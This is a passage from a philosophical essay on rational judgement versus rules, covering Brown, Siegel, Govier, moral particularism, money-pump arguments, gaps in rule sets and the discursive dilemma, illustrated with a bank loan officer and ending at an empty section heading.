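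By 1994 Brown agreed that he had overstated the point. He now held that Crusoe is at a disadvantage, and that how much this matters depends on the question. Crusoe can test whether a raft floats by launching it, but if he catches a strange fever, he may not know what it is or have anyone to ask. For Brown, being rational largely means making good use of the resources one has. A carpenter with primitive tools will make worse tables than one with better tools, but she may be no worse at her craft. When the resources are too poor, the rational course is to suspend judgement. Someone who has to decide anyway may have to do so on a less than rational basis.

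Brown's revised view demands more than Healy's of anyone who, unlike Crusoe, has other people to consult. Colleagues could in principle check almost any loan decision, so Healy's condition doesn't distinguish a loan officer who consults them from one who avoids them. Brown's does, because the officer who avoids them is neglecting an available resource.

Brown wrote in 1988 that agreement with the majority is neither necessary nor sufficient for rationality, and that experts need only submit their judgements to their peers and take the response seriously. He regarded both Einstein and Bohr as rational in their long dispute over quantum mechanics. If agreement were necessary, anyone with a new idea would be irrational until she had won over most of her field. The N-ray affair illustrates why agreement isn't sufficient, since Blondlot's colleagues agreed with him.

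### Whether a good procedure is enough

Siegel objects in *Rationality And Judgment* that Brown's account makes rationality a matter of procedure alone. He quotes a 1988 passage in which Brown describes an expert who gathers information, applies whatever rules are available, weighs the alternatives, discusses her judgement with her peers and reconsiders it. Brown says the result is a rational decision. Siegel uses the example of the judgement that Amsterdam and Miami are both culturally heterogeneous. If the same steps had led to the opposite judgement, that would apparently have been rational too, whatever the evidence. He adds that Brown's insistence on basing rational beliefs on reasons is hard to explain if the content of the belief makes no difference.

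Brown can answer part of this because, by Healy's account, Brown's 1988 model already excluded beliefs formed against the evidence or on irrelevant evidence. Healy (1994), in *Rationality, Judgment, and Argument Assessment*, also denies that exercising judgement itself warrants a belief. The warrant comes from the evidence, and judgement helps people see whether there is enough of it. Two officers may therefore take the same steps and only one reach a rational decision, because the other counted the applicant's neat handwriting as evidence.

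But anyone who gives this answer concedes much of what Siegel wants, because someone has to judge whether the officer weighed the evidence well, and a list of completed steps won't show that. Siegel remarks that Brown asks for an assessment of the evidence when he should ask for a competent one. Brown can still hold that a competent assessment may lead to a false belief, as with the astronomers who rejected Aristarchus, and that competent people may differ. Healy likewise expects several assessments of the same argument to be justified, within a limited range.

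### Siegel's route from judgement to rules

Siegel also argues that judgement can't be independent of rules. If judgements can be good or bad, people need criteria to tell which are which. Criteria have to be applied consistently, and consistency means conforming to rules. He accepts that a person can judge well without thinking of any rule, but holds that anyone who evaluates her decision relies on rules.

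Some judgements are clearly bad. The philosopher Trudy Govier, who otherwise largely accepts Brown's account, says that people often need good judgement and have bad judgement.

The argument that a justified judgement needs criteria is sound if those criteria can be loose. An editor may see that one draft is better than another before she can say why, but if the writer disagrees, she has to point to something in the text. Govier's own criteria for good judgement include sensitivity, a sense of what is realistic and a sense of proportion. These are maxims, so they leave room for disagreement.

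Siegel illustrates consistency with an example from Govier. A teacher asked a class of nine-year-olds, including Govier's daughter, to write an essay evaluating their own characters, accomplishments and goals. Govier thought the teacher had shown bad judgement because children of that age can't do this. Siegel replies that if she is right, her view must apply to nine-year-olds generally and must not change with her mood or her work schedule. He is plainly right about her mood, but it is less clear that the view must apply to every nine-year-old, since an unusually reflective child might write a good essay. Govier could consistently make an exception for that child, but she would have to say how the child differs from the others.

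The last step, from consistency to rules, depends on what counts as a rule. Siegel's examples include "treat like cases alike" and "no difference in judgments without a relevant difference in reasons for them".

### Which cases are alike?

Suppose three applicants have the same score and each had an unusually low income last year. One was on parental leave and another took an unpaid year to travel, and both are back at work. The third applicant's employer cut her hours but has since restored them. The officer can lend to or refuse each of them, so there are 2³ = 8 possible sets of decisions.

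If all three cases are alike, only two of the eight possible sets of decisions are consistent, lending to everybody and lending to nobody. If the traveller differs from the other two because he chose to give up his income, four are consistent, since the officer can decide about him separately. If each applicant differs from the others in some relevant way, all eight are consistent. In general, an officer who sorts her cases into *k* groups of like cases has 2ᵏ consistent sets of decisions. The principle "treat like cases alike" doesn't determine how many groups there are or, even when there is only one, whether to lend to everybody or nobody.

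So the instruction doesn't decide any case until someone has judged which differences matter, and even then it doesn't decide whether to lend. It resembles a rule, but a clerk couldn't check whether two cases are relevantly similar the way she checks a date of birth. Kant's argument about applying rules, which Govier cites in *Formalism and Informalism in Theories of Reasoning and Argument*, is especially strong here because relevant similarity is the instruction's only condition.

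The instruction still rules out a good deal. If the officer lent to one applicant and refused another, and admits that nothing relevant distinguishes them, she has made a mistake with one of them, even if nobody yet knows which. To justify treating them differently, she has to name a relevant difference between the applicants, not a change in her own mood. Other people can then ask whether that difference exists and whether it should matter.

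Siegel could accept nearly all of this. He says explicitly that he isn't claiming that rules can resolve every case. In his mixed theory, good reasons are central, and people need judgement to apply rules and rules or principles to evaluate judgements. His argument succeeds against the view that a judgement needs no general standard, but it doesn't show that a bank could write the standards down and dispense with the officer. Brown and Govier never opposed using rules where they are available, so the two sides are closer than the labels "classical model" and "judgement model" suggest.

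### Exceptions without end

Govier objects to relying on rules alone because many useful rules hold only if other things are equal, and it takes judgement to see whether they are. According to Freeman's (2002) review of Govier's book *The Philosophy of Argument*, she argues that nobody could replace this condition with a full list of exceptions, because there are too many factors and combinations of factors.

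Even when the rules of logic are strict, a logician may have to decide what kind of argument someone is making before she knows which rules to apply. Govier considers someone who says that if it's raining, the streets are wet, and that the streets are awfully wet, so it has probably been raining. If the speaker means this as a deductive proof, it is a textbook fallacy, since a burst pipe could also wet the streets. If the speaker is looking for the best explanation, it may be quite reasonable.

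Govier wrote this in the 1980s, when she also doubted that machines could translate languages by following rules. In a later preface she says she was over-confident in claiming that there are no exceptionless rules for interpreting speech, and allows that programmers might be able to code the cues people use. Machines now routinely interpret such remarks, which weakens any claim that only people can do this but doesn't supply the full list of exceptions.

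The British philosopher Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of moral particularism, takes the argument about exceptions further. Particularism is the view that moral thought doesn't depend on a supply of moral principles. Dancy supports it with holism about reasons, the idea that a feature that favours an act in one case may count for nothing, or count against it, in another. Levine, in *Jonathan Dancy's particularism*, gives the example of pleasure. It is often good, but when someone enjoys watching another person's pain, the pleasure makes matters worse, even if the sufferer never knows of it. A milder example comes from lending, where a low income usually counts against an applicant, but much less so if its cause was temporary and is over.

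Siegel's appeal to consistency is compatible with holism, even though holism holds that a good reason in one case may not be a good reason in the next. Siegel says only that a good reason must remain one in all relevantly similar circumstances. Dancy can accept this and add that nobody can list in advance which circumstances are relevantly similar. The principle of consistency is no more help in deciding cases than "treat like cases alike" was.

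Someone who prefers rules can also accept holism and write the exceptions into the rules. The bank could instruct its officers to count a low income against an applicant unless the cause was temporary and has ended. To answer this, a particularist must show that the list of exceptions would never be complete, or that only someone with judgement could apply it. This is more plausible for morality as a whole than for lending, where a list of twenty common causes might cover most applicants with a temporary drop in income.

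It is not obvious that every reason can count for an act in one case and against it in another. If an act makes an animal suffer, that always seems to count against it, even when something else counts more. Cullity (2018) defends a middle position, weak particularism, which allows that some considerations always count the same way.

Even reasons that always count for an act, or always count against it, have to be weighed against each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* explains that some principles specify only what each feature contributes to making an act right or wrong, not how to add the contributions up. Some philosophers try to rank the principles, while others leave the balance to judgement. So people who aren't particularists can also think judgement is indispensable. W. D. Ross, writing in 1930, recognised general duties such as keeping promises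 and helping others, but thought that no rule settles every conflict between them. He quoted Aristotle's remark that the decision rests with perception.

### Practical wisdom

Aristotle called the ability to make such decisions well *phronesis*, usually translated as practical wisdom. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* he describes it as the ability to deliberate well about what is good for a human life as a whole. It requires knowledge of particulars as well as general truths. Someone who knows that light meat is healthy, but not which meats are light, won't make anybody healthy, whereas someone who knows only that chicken is healthy might. Knowledge of particulars comes from experience, which young people lack, so Aristotle thinks they can be excellent at geometry but not practically wise.

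Healy notes that Aristotle's practical wisdom has much in common with skilled judgement. People acquire both through training and practice, and both become second nature. But Brown's judgement doesn't require good ends, as Aristotle's wisdom does. A swindler who is expert at telling which pensioners will sign a bad contract, and who tests his impressions carefully, has judgement in Brown's sense. A loan officer who aimed at practical wisdom would have to consider whether a loan might ruin the applicant, even if the bank expected to profit from it.

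Practical wisdom is hard to use as a test of particular decisions. Aristotle explains virtue partly by what a practically wise person would decide, so anyone applying the test must first find such a person. If people recognise her by her good decisions, they already have another way of telling which decisions are good. If they go by her reputation, they are relying on agreement, which misled the physicists who believed in N-rays.

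Aristotle's account of fairness is easier to apply. Laws are general, so they sometimes give the wrong result in a case that the lawmaker didn't foresee. A fair person then decides as the lawmaker would have if they had known about the case. The officer can consider what the designers of the bank's model would have said about income during parental leave, or ask them if they still work at the bank.

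### Surviving the counter-arguments

Cailloux and Meinard (2019), in *A formal framework for deliberated judgment*, base their standard on the conclusions a decision-maker would accept after considering all the relevant arguments and counter-arguments, so no one has to identify a wise person. One argument trumps another if the decision-maker thinks it makes the other ineffective. An argument is decisive if no other argument trumps it, whatever her mood and whatever else she has in mind. A conclusion is *justifiable* if at least one decisive argument supports it. It is *untenable* if every argument for it is always trumped by some decisive argument.

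In their example, a person expects rain tomorrow because the forecast predicts it. She then reflects that forecasts are often wrong, which trumps her argument. But she also accepts that forecasts are right more often than wrong, which trumps the objection. She can now build this reply into a longer argument: the forecast predicts rain and, although forecasts are sometimes wrong, they are right often enough to rely on. If nothing trumps the longer argument, it is decisive and her expectation of rain is justifiable.

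Two incompatible conclusions can both be justifiable. If two equally credible forecasters disagree and a decision-maker has no other information, she may have a decisive argument for each conclusion. Cailloux and Meinard don't regard this as incoherent, because the arguments are equally good.

Nobody can survey every possible argument, so Cailloux and Meinard prove that an analyst can identify someone's justifiable conclusions by questioning her about particular arguments if four conditions hold. She must not change her mind about whether one argument trumps another unless some further argument trumps the first. She must accept arguments repaired in the way just described. No argument may face infinitely many objections, and no chain of objections to objections may go on for ever or run in a circle. Cailloux and Meinard call these conditions "quite heroic", and also prove a version that needs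 only a limited set of clear arguments, provided that the set covers the subject well enough.

Govier found a similar difficulty in the logician Ralph Johnson's view that a good argument must deal with the objections to it. Replies to objections are arguments too, so they would also have to deal with objections, and so on without end. According to Freeman, Govier proposes that people answer the strong objections to their conclusion or argument, and regard their case as good until a new objection needs an answer. Freeman thinks background knowledge can further reduce the number of objections they have to answer, because a critic who suggests a far-fetched alternative should first have to show that it is a real possibility.

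The more serious weakness is that Cailloux and Meinard measure arguments by the decision-maker's own standards. A prejudiced officer who dismisses every objection to her prejudice has a stable judgement. Stability under counter-arguments is evidence of a good judgement only if the person can recognise a good objection, and, as Brown says, that requires expertise and other people's criticism.

### What the officer must say, show and submit

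The loan officer who wants to approve the applicant back from parental leave has to say why she would lend, but she doesn't have to state a rule she followed or prove that the applicant will repay. If she is an expert, "I have a good feeling about this one" might justify a closer look, but not a loan. "The low income came from a leave that has ended" is a reason others can examine. She should also be able to say which other applicants that reason applies to. If she would refuse the traveller who is back at work, she needs to identify a difference between the two that is relevant to repayment.

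She must then show that the reason is true and that it matters. A recent payslip or a call to the employer would establish that the applicant is back on full salary. A colleague might object that the leave explains only part of the 14% estimate, and that the true figure may still be above the bank's cutoff. The officer can test this by rerunning the model with the normal salary. If the estimate falls to 8%, she has a good reply. If it falls only to 13%, something else in the file is keeping it high, and her argument fails unless she can explain that too. Her experience with earlier applicants may help, but only if she can show how those loans turned out.

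Finally, she must submit the decision to someone who can criticise it, preferably a colleague who hasn't met the applicant and doesn't share her liking for them. She must answer the colleague's strong objections, and be willing to refuse the loan if she can't, but she doesn't have to persuade the colleague. If they still disagree, both may be rational, and the bank will have to let one of them make the final decision.

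## What consistency and completeness require

The loan officer and the colleague who reviews her decision can disagree about an applicant and both be rational. But if the officer believed both that the applicant had gone back to work and that the applicant hadn't, she would have made a mistake, whether or not she was following rules. Judgement therefore has to meet some standard of consistency, though it is less clear that it has to be complete. "Consistent" and "complete" also mean different things depending on what they describe.

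| | Consistent if | Complete if |
|---|---|---|
| A person's preferences | they don't conflict, for instance by running in a circle | she ranks every pair of options, with ties allowed |
| A set of rules | no case gets two incompatible answers | every case gets an answer |
| Decisions across cases | like cases get like decisions | every case that comes up gets a decision |
| Judgements held together by a person or group | they could all be true at once | they answer every question on the agenda |

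A bank with consistent rules may still make inconsistent decisions if two clerks read a rule differently or one officer decides the same file differently on different days, as experts often do.

### Preferences that run in a circle

Expected utility theory assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. If X ≽ Y means that a person likes X at least as much as Y, then for all options X, Y and Z:

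$$\text{Completeness: } X \succeq Y \ \text{ or } \ Y \succeq X$$

$$\text{Transitivity: if } X \succeq Y \text{ and } Y \succeq Z, \text{ then } X \succeq Z$$

If X ≽ Y and Y ≽ X both hold for someone, she is indifferent between X and Y. If only X ≽ Y holds, she prefers X. If neither holds, she has not ranked them, so her preferences are incomplete.

The best-known argument against preferences that run in a circle is the money pump. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, gives an example set in 1955. A new professor holds contract A, a full professorship at $5,000. Contract B is an associate professorship at $5,500, and contract C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. She prefers A to B and B to C because each step up in rank costs her only $500, but she prefers C to A because the $1,000 difference matters more to her than rank. A corrupt dean lets her swap A for C, then C for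 B, then B for A, charging $20 each time. She prefers each new contract to the one she gives up, yet she ends with the contract she started with and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the trades.

A professor who knew the dean's plan would see that taking B leads to paying for A, and would keep C instead. Gustafsson accepts this objection and changes the offers. The dean now begins by offering to let her keep contract A for $20, with no further offers. If she refuses, he will offer to swap A for B free of charge, and if she refuses that, to swap A for C. She knows all this and works backwards. At the last offer she would take C. When the dean offers B, she will therefore be choosing between B and C, and she would take B. So she is now choosing between B and keeping A for $20, and she prefers A even at that price. She pays $20 to keep a contract that she could have kept for nothing by refusing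 all three offers.

Gustafsson blames her preferences, since she reasoned correctly from them. He assumes that at each choice she considers only the options still open. If she could commit to refusing every offer, she would keep her money, but she would have to turn down C at the last offer even though she prefers it to A.

Mongin (2012) points out in *The Extended Money Pump Argument* that the classic argument covers only circles of strict preference. Someone who is indifferent between A and B and between B and C, but prefers C to A, also violates transitivity, and the dean's original trick doesn't work on her. Mongin discusses Gustafsson's attempt to extend the argument to such people, which replaces the options with lotteries and needs an extra principle about choice under risk.

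### Must a person rank everything?

Simon's job-seeker, who has no common unit for salary, climate and prestige, may be unable to rank two jobs and still have no circular preferences. In 1962 the economist Robert Aumann called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" axiom of utility theory and doubted that rationality demands it (quoted in Lederman 2023, *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*). According to *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009), defenders of the axiom have often replied that "people, in the end, make choices". But a choice need not express a ranking, since someone who has to accept one of two jobs by Friday may just pick one without deciding which is better.

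The small-improvement argument is meant to show that a person who prefers neither of two options isn't always indifferent between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* illustrates it with an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz. A person can have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither seems better. If the two were equal, any improvement to the legal career, such as another $1,000 a year, would make it the better one. But the extra $1,000 doesn't seem to make it better, so the two careers aren't equal, even though neither is better.

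The argument may show only that the comparison is vague, not that it fails. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and it may likewise be indeterminate which career is better. Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, objects that the argument can't be used to distinguish this indeterminacy from a failure of comparison. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2023), in *The case for comparability*, argue from the logic of comparative words that if two things can each be assessed for goodness at all, then one is at least as good as the other. They hold that the same goes for every genuine comparative in ordinary language, and that we need this principle to explain why certain everyday inferences seem plainly valid. Even if they are right, the person choosing might be unable to find out which career is better.

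Ruth Chang accepts that neither career is better and that they aren't equal, but denies that they are incomparable. She proposes a fourth relation, being "on a par". Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. She imagines a line of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, from Michelangelo down to someone clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with the last sculptor. Chang thinks that one small step can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so, going back up the line, Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo too. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, replies that the argument exploits the vagueness of "comparable". Similar reasoning would make a single grain a heap, because removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something that isn't one.

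The person has no definite ranking to act on, whether the careers are incomparable, on a par or only vaguely related. The difference still matters to Chang, because she holds that people can choose rationally between options on a par but not between incomparable ones.

Gustafsson argues that a money pump can punish gaps as well as circles. Suppose a lawyer earns $100,000 and has no ranking of her job against a post in an orchestra. She would have none even if her job paid $98,000 or the orchestra's hours were slightly worse. She knows that an exploiter will make up to four offers, stopping as soon as she accepts one:

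1. She pays $1,000 and keeps her job.
2. She pays $2,000 and keeps her job.
3. She swaps her job for the orchestra post.
4. She swaps her job for the orchestra post with worse hours.

At the fourth offer she might accept or refuse. Refusing the third offer therefore risks the worse hours and can't lead to anything she prefers to the good orchestra post, so if she is cautious she will accept it. At the second offer she will then choose between keeping her job but losing $2,000 and taking the orchestra post, and she might choose either. Refusing the first offer therefore risks losing $2,000 and can't lead to anything she prefers to losing $1,000. So she pays $1,000 to keep a job she could have kept for nothing.

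This argument is much weaker than the one against circles. The lawyer can refuse all four offers without ever turning down something she prefers to her present job, whereas the professor had to turn down C. The lawyer loses money only if she can't rely on herself to keep refusing. The philosopher John Broome, for instance, thinks that someone who has chosen law over music has also chosen it over worse jobs in music, and should stick to that choice unless she is ready to disown it. Gustafsson replies that what she turned down earlier is a sunk cost, but his argument depends on that assumption and several others. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden reject the claim that people with incomplete preferences are necessarily open to money pumps in *A Broomean model of rationality and reasoning* (2018).

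Giving up completeness creates a problem, which Lederman illustrates with fruit. A shopper likes having more apples and more oranges but has no settled rate of exchange between them. She doesn't prefer trading two oranges for four apples to keeping what she has, nor does she prefer trading two apples for four oranges. Someone offers to toss a fair coin to decide which of these trades she makes. On average she would gain 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 2 = 1 apple and, likewise, one orange, and she would certainly like one more of each. Yet however the coin lands, she will make a trade that she doesn't prefer to keeping what she has. Lederman finds it plausible that nobody should prefer a lottery to what she has unless she prefers at least one of its outcomes to what she has. He proves that, when incompleteness is widespread enough, this principle conflicts with the independence axiom of expected utility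 theory. The axiom holds that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, shouldn't change which of them a person prefers. So anyone who drops completeness must either revise more of the theory or accept a preference for the coin toss.

That drawback affects theorists more than the lawyer. The arguments give her good reason to avoid circular preferences, but only some reason to be careful about trades where her preferences have gaps.

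### Gaps and conflicts in a set of rules

A person with a gap in her preferences can pick, but a clerk who finds a gap in the rules may have no authority to do so. Suppose a benefits office works with three rules:

- Pay anyone who earns less than 200 a week.
- Refuse anyone with savings above 10,000.
- Pay anyone who cares full time for a disabled relative.

No rule covers a man who earns 300 a week, has savings of 2,000 and cares for nobody, so he falls into a gap. A woman who earns 150 and has savings of 15,000 falls under two rules that conflict, because the clerk should pay her because of her income and refuse her because of her savings. Three yes-or-no conditions give 2³ = 8 kinds of claimant. Four get a single answer, three get incompatible answers and one gets none.

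A computer program may hide the conflict. If it goes through the rules in order and stops at the first one that applies, it will pay the woman when the programmer listed the income rule first and refuse her when the savings rule comes first. People may not notice that the order of the list decided her claim.

The office can repair the scheme by letting the savings rule override the others and refusing everyone no rule covers. All eight kinds of claimant then get exactly one answer, so the scheme is consistent and complete. But it may still be unfair, because a full-time carer with no income and savings of 10,001 gets nothing.

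The repair also assumes that clerks can tell whether the conditions hold. It may be unclear whether a student who spends five nights a week looking after her disabled grandmother counts as a full-time carer. The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this the open texture of rules. In *The Concept of Law* (1961) he argued that general words have a core of clear cases and a fringe of doubtful ones. A ban on vehicles in a park plainly covers an ordinary car, but perhaps not a child's electric toy car. Lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts, so Hart thought that judges sometimes have to choose an answer that the law doesn't supply.

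The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin replied that the law contains principles as well as rules. His best-known example is *Riggs v. Palmer*, an 1889 New York case about a young man who had murdered his grandfather to inherit under the will. Read literally, the statutes on wills gave him the property. The court denied it to him on the principle that nobody should profit from his own wrong. Dworkin held that a judge in a hard case should look for the decision that follows from the best overall justification of the existing law. He also held that there is almost always a right answer, even if good lawyers disagree about it and nobody can prove it.

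If Dworkin is right, the law may be nearly complete although its rules aren't. That wouldn't help a programmer, because Dworkin's principles are maxims that someone has to weigh. But judges could then be wrong in a hard case, and would have a reason to keep looking for a better argument. Palmer's case supports Dworkin's claim that courts use principles, but it is poor evidence that every hard case has a right answer, because few people would want a murderer to inherit. The student carer is a better test. If the legislature never thought about part-time residence and the scheme's purposes support both answers, it is hard to see what would make one of them right.

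The benefits office has to answer the student, since leaving her claim undecided has the same effect as refusing it. So completeness can be required of decisions even where the rules are incomplete. If the office pays her, it must also pay the next student in the same position or identify a relevant difference. One decision can therefore start a rule, which is the most persuasive part of Siegel's argument from consistency to rules.

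### Three judges and one verdict

Several people can each be consistent and still produce an inconsistent result together. Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant broke a contract. They agree that she is liable if and only if she did a certain act and had a contractual duty not to do it.

| | She did the act | She had a duty not to | She is liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
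| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge's views are consistent, but different majorities hold that the defendant did the act, that she had a duty not to, and that she isn't liable. Together, these findings contradict the legal test that all three judges accept. Theorists call this the discursive dilemma.

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that the trouble isn't peculiar to majority voting. Their theorem covers any group of two or more people whose agenda includes at least two independent propositions and a compound of them, such as "both are true". It sets three conditions on the method of combining judgements:

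- Universal domain: the method works for every combination of judgements that individually rational members might hold.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference which member holds which judgements.
- Systematicity: the group's judgement on each proposition depends only on the members' judgements on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

No method that satisfies all three conditions can guarantee collective judgements that are complete, consistent and deductively closed. Judgements are deductively closed when the group also accepts whatever follows from what it accepts. A group must therefore give up at least one of these conditions or guarantees.

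| Way out | Finding in the contract case | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on the act and the duty, then derive liability | Liable | Systematicity |
| Vote only on liability | Not liable | Completeness |
| Accept only what all three judges accept | None on act, duty or liability | Completeness |
| Let Judge 1 decide everything | Liable | Anonymity |
| Use majority voting only where judges line up suitably | Majority voting not allowed | Universal domain |

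The last route comes from List (2002), *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, which shows that majority voting is safe if the members can be lined up so that, on every proposition, those who accept it are all on one side and those who reject it are all on the other. Suppose Judge 3 also denied the duty. In the order 1, 2, 3, the judges would then divide between 2 and 3 on the act, and between 1 and 2 on both the duty and liability. With an odd number of members, the majority always agrees with the person in the middle, here Judge 2, so its judgements are as consistent as that person's. The original three judges can't line up like this, because each is alone on one question and so would have to stand at one of the line's two ends.

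A threshold below unanimity can also prevent contradiction in the contract case. If a larger panel accepts a proposition only when more than two-thirds of its members do, it can't accept all three of "she did the act", "she had a duty" and "she isn't liable". Fewer than a third of the members would have rejected each proposition, so at least one member would have accepted all three, which no consistent member does. But the panel may still accept that she did the act and had the duty without accepting that she is liable, so it loses deductive closure as well as completeness.

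Voting on the reasons and voting on the outcome both avoid contradiction, yet the defendant wins under one and loses under the other. The court therefore can't use consistency to choose between them. The judges should vote on the reasons if it matters most that the court's reasons support its verdict and guide later courts, or on the outcome if it matters most not to hold someone liable when most of the judges think that person committed no breach.

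Groups have similar trouble with preferences. If one director ranks three projects A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A and a third ranks them C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The board's majority preferences form a cycle, although no individual director's do. In a second paper, *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2004) compare their theorem with established results about combining preferences.

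### What reasoning can repair

A single person might hope to reach consistency and completeness by thinking harder. Broome distinguishes rationality, which concerns how a person's attitudes fit together at one time, from reasoning, a conscious process in which some attitudes lead her to form another. Many writers list the requirements of rationality and assume that people can meet them by reasoning. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden built a formal model of Broome's account to test that assumption.

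In the model, a person's mind is a set *C* of attitudes, such as beliefs, intentions and preferences. A reasoning rule consists of some premise attitudes *P* and a conclusion *c*. If she holds all the premises, she adds the conclusion:

$$C \ \text{ becomes } \ C \cup \{c\} \quad \text{if } P \subseteq C$$

Someone who intends to swim and believes that swimming requires undressing comes to intend to undress. If she lacks either the intention to swim or the belief, nothing changes.

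The model divides most requirements of rationality into three types. A consistency requirement forbids holding certain attitudes together, such as the belief that it is raining and the belief that it isn't. A completeness requirement forbids holding none of the attitudes in a certain set, as when someone neither prefers law to music, nor prefers music to law, nor is indifferent between them. A closedness requirement says that anyone who holds certain attitudes must also hold another. Transitivity is an example, because someone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C.

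Dietrich and colleagues prove a theorem about each type. For any theory of rationality, some system of reasoning rules achieves all the theory's closedness requirements and never makes a consistent mind inconsistent. The proof gives a person one rule for each of these requirements. If her mind is consistent, she could in principle extend it to a fully rational one. That mind already contains everything the rules will add, so the additions can't make hers inconsistent.

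By contrast, no system of reasoning rules can ensure that a reasoner meets a consistency requirement. Reasoning in Broome's sense never removes anything, so someone who starts out believing both that it is raining and that it isn't will still hold both beliefs, however many conclusions she draws.

Reasoning can generally achieve completeness only by risking inconsistency. A person who lacks a preference between law and music could fill that gap by adopting the rule "always prefer law to music". But if she already prefers music to teaching and teaching to law, the new preference creates a circle. According to the theorem, no reasoning system that preserves consistency can achieve a completeness requirement if each attitude that would satisfy it could conflict with others she might consistently hold. Nearly all attitudes could conflict with others in this way.

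The negative results follow quickly from the assumption that reasoning can't start from the absence of an attitude or end in one. A database can delete the older of two contradictory entries, so the theorems don't apply to every procedure that a computer could run. People can also still remove a conflict indirectly. Dietrich and colleagues suggest that reasoning may undermine the grounds for a belief, which then fades by itself, or may produce a conscious belief that crowds out an unconscious one. In *The Relationship Between Rationality and Reasoning in Rational Choice and Behavioural Economics*, Staras (2019) applies the model to Leonard Savage's discovery that his own choices between some gambles broke one of his axioms. When Savage redescribed the gambles as numbered lottery tickets, one of his preferences reversed, although something other than his reasoning removed the old preference.

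The theorems weaken the case for completeness more than the case for consistency. People lose beliefs when they notice a contradiction. But Dietrich and colleagues doubt that rationality requires someone to rank law and music if she has no way to reach a ranking from what she already believes and prefers. They add that economists may be too quick to blame errors of reasoning when people choose one option in one setting and its rival in another. These people may have reasoned well but had no preference, so the wording of the question or the order of the options determined their choice.

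A person who knows that she must take one of several equally good options, or get something worse, should settle on one of them. This requirement is similar to completeness but harder to give up. In the story of Buridan's ass, a donkey midway between two identical bales of hay starves because it can't decide. It has ranked its options, since it likes the bales equally and prefers either to starving, but it hasn't formed an intention to eat from one of them. Broome thinks a person in this position can reason her way to intending either option. Dietrich and colleagues point out that nothing in their model stops her from reasoning to both, which would leave her with conflicting intentions and no way to reason one of them away.

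### Consistent and wrong

Consistent judgements can still be false. The psychologist Kenneth Hammond distinguished coherence, how well a person's judgements fit one another, from correspondence, how well they fit the facts (he had in mind, for example, checking a forecast against the weather). Polonioli (2015), in *The uses and abuses of the coherence*, traces how later researchers used the distinction.

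Suppose 14% of a group of borrowers default and 86% repay. One officer puts the chance of default at 5% and the chance of repayment at 95%. Her figures add to 100%, so they are coherent, but each is nine points out. Another officer says 13% and 85%. His figures add to only 98%, so they can't both be right, yet each is within one point of the truth. If the bank has to act on one officer's estimate of default, it should use his. Asking the first officer again won't expose her error if she gives the same answer every time.

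The second officer's inconsistency is still useful evidence, because it lets the bank know that at least one of his figures is wrong without waiting for any borrower to default or repay. The bank may have to wait years to check the first officer's figures.

Polonioli reports research in which simple rules of thumb that violate transitivity made better inferences than methods that respect it, though critics dispute some of this work. The researchers concluded that more coherence doesn't always bring more accuracy. Polonioli also objects that "correspondence" has come to cover speed, saving effort and even evolutionary fitness, and proposes asking instead whether people follow the norms of rationality and whether they achieve their goals. His proposal helps with preferences, which can't be true or false as forecasts can. Someone's preference for law over music can still lead her into a life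 that frustrates everything else she wants.

### What binds the officer and what binds the program

Consistency applies to both rules and judgement, but at different times. Programmers have to look for conflicts in advance, because otherwise the order of the instructions may determine the result. The officer can't check all her beliefs against one another, and by the theorem on consistency she can't make sure by reasoning alone that no conflict remains. But she can be expected to treat a conflict as proof of a mistake once somebody points it out. If she tells the colleague that a temporary drop in income never matters and then refuses the traveller because of one, she has to withdraw the principle or the refusal. She can also be expected to correct a circle in her preferences among applicants once it is pointed out, because it would make her final choice depend on the order in which she compared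 them.

The officer also has to accept what follows from her reasons, at least where it bears on the decision. Broome requires people to believe only the consequences of their beliefs that they care about. So she may ignore most of what follows from the applicant's payslip, but not that the salary on it is too low to cover the repayments.

An algorithm must be complete by definition, because it is guaranteed to finish its task. A set of rules with a gap isn't an algorithm for deciding every claim, however precise its instructions are. The officer doesn't have to hold a view on every question. She may have no opinion on whether a career break predicts default, and no ranking of two applicants with different strengths. Her job may still require her to decide both applications by Friday, but she can meet this duty to act without inventing a preference. For example, she can follow the model where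 she has no judgement of her own, or pass the file to someone who knows more.

Schipper requires that the same input always give the same output, whoever applies the rules, but only for algorithms. An officer doesn't have to agree with her colleagues, but she must treat similar files the same way each time.

Software doesn't automatically meet these requirements. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science treats whether the outputs of AI systems contradict one another as an empirical question, although machines can seem rational by definition because people tend to associate rationality with cold calculation. A bank that uses a language model to read applicants' letters would have to test the model's consistency, for instance by giving it the same facts in different words and counting how often the recommendation changes.

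## Experts and formulas compared on the same cases

A loan officer can be consistent and still be wrong, so a bank that wants to know whether she or its scoring model predicts better has to check both sets of predictions against what borrowers later did. Psychologists have made such comparisons since at least 1954, when the American Paul Meehl published a book reviewing the evidence. In the comparisons that follow, the experts decide without seeing the formula's answer, unlike an officer who sees a score and may override it.

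### Wins, ties and losses

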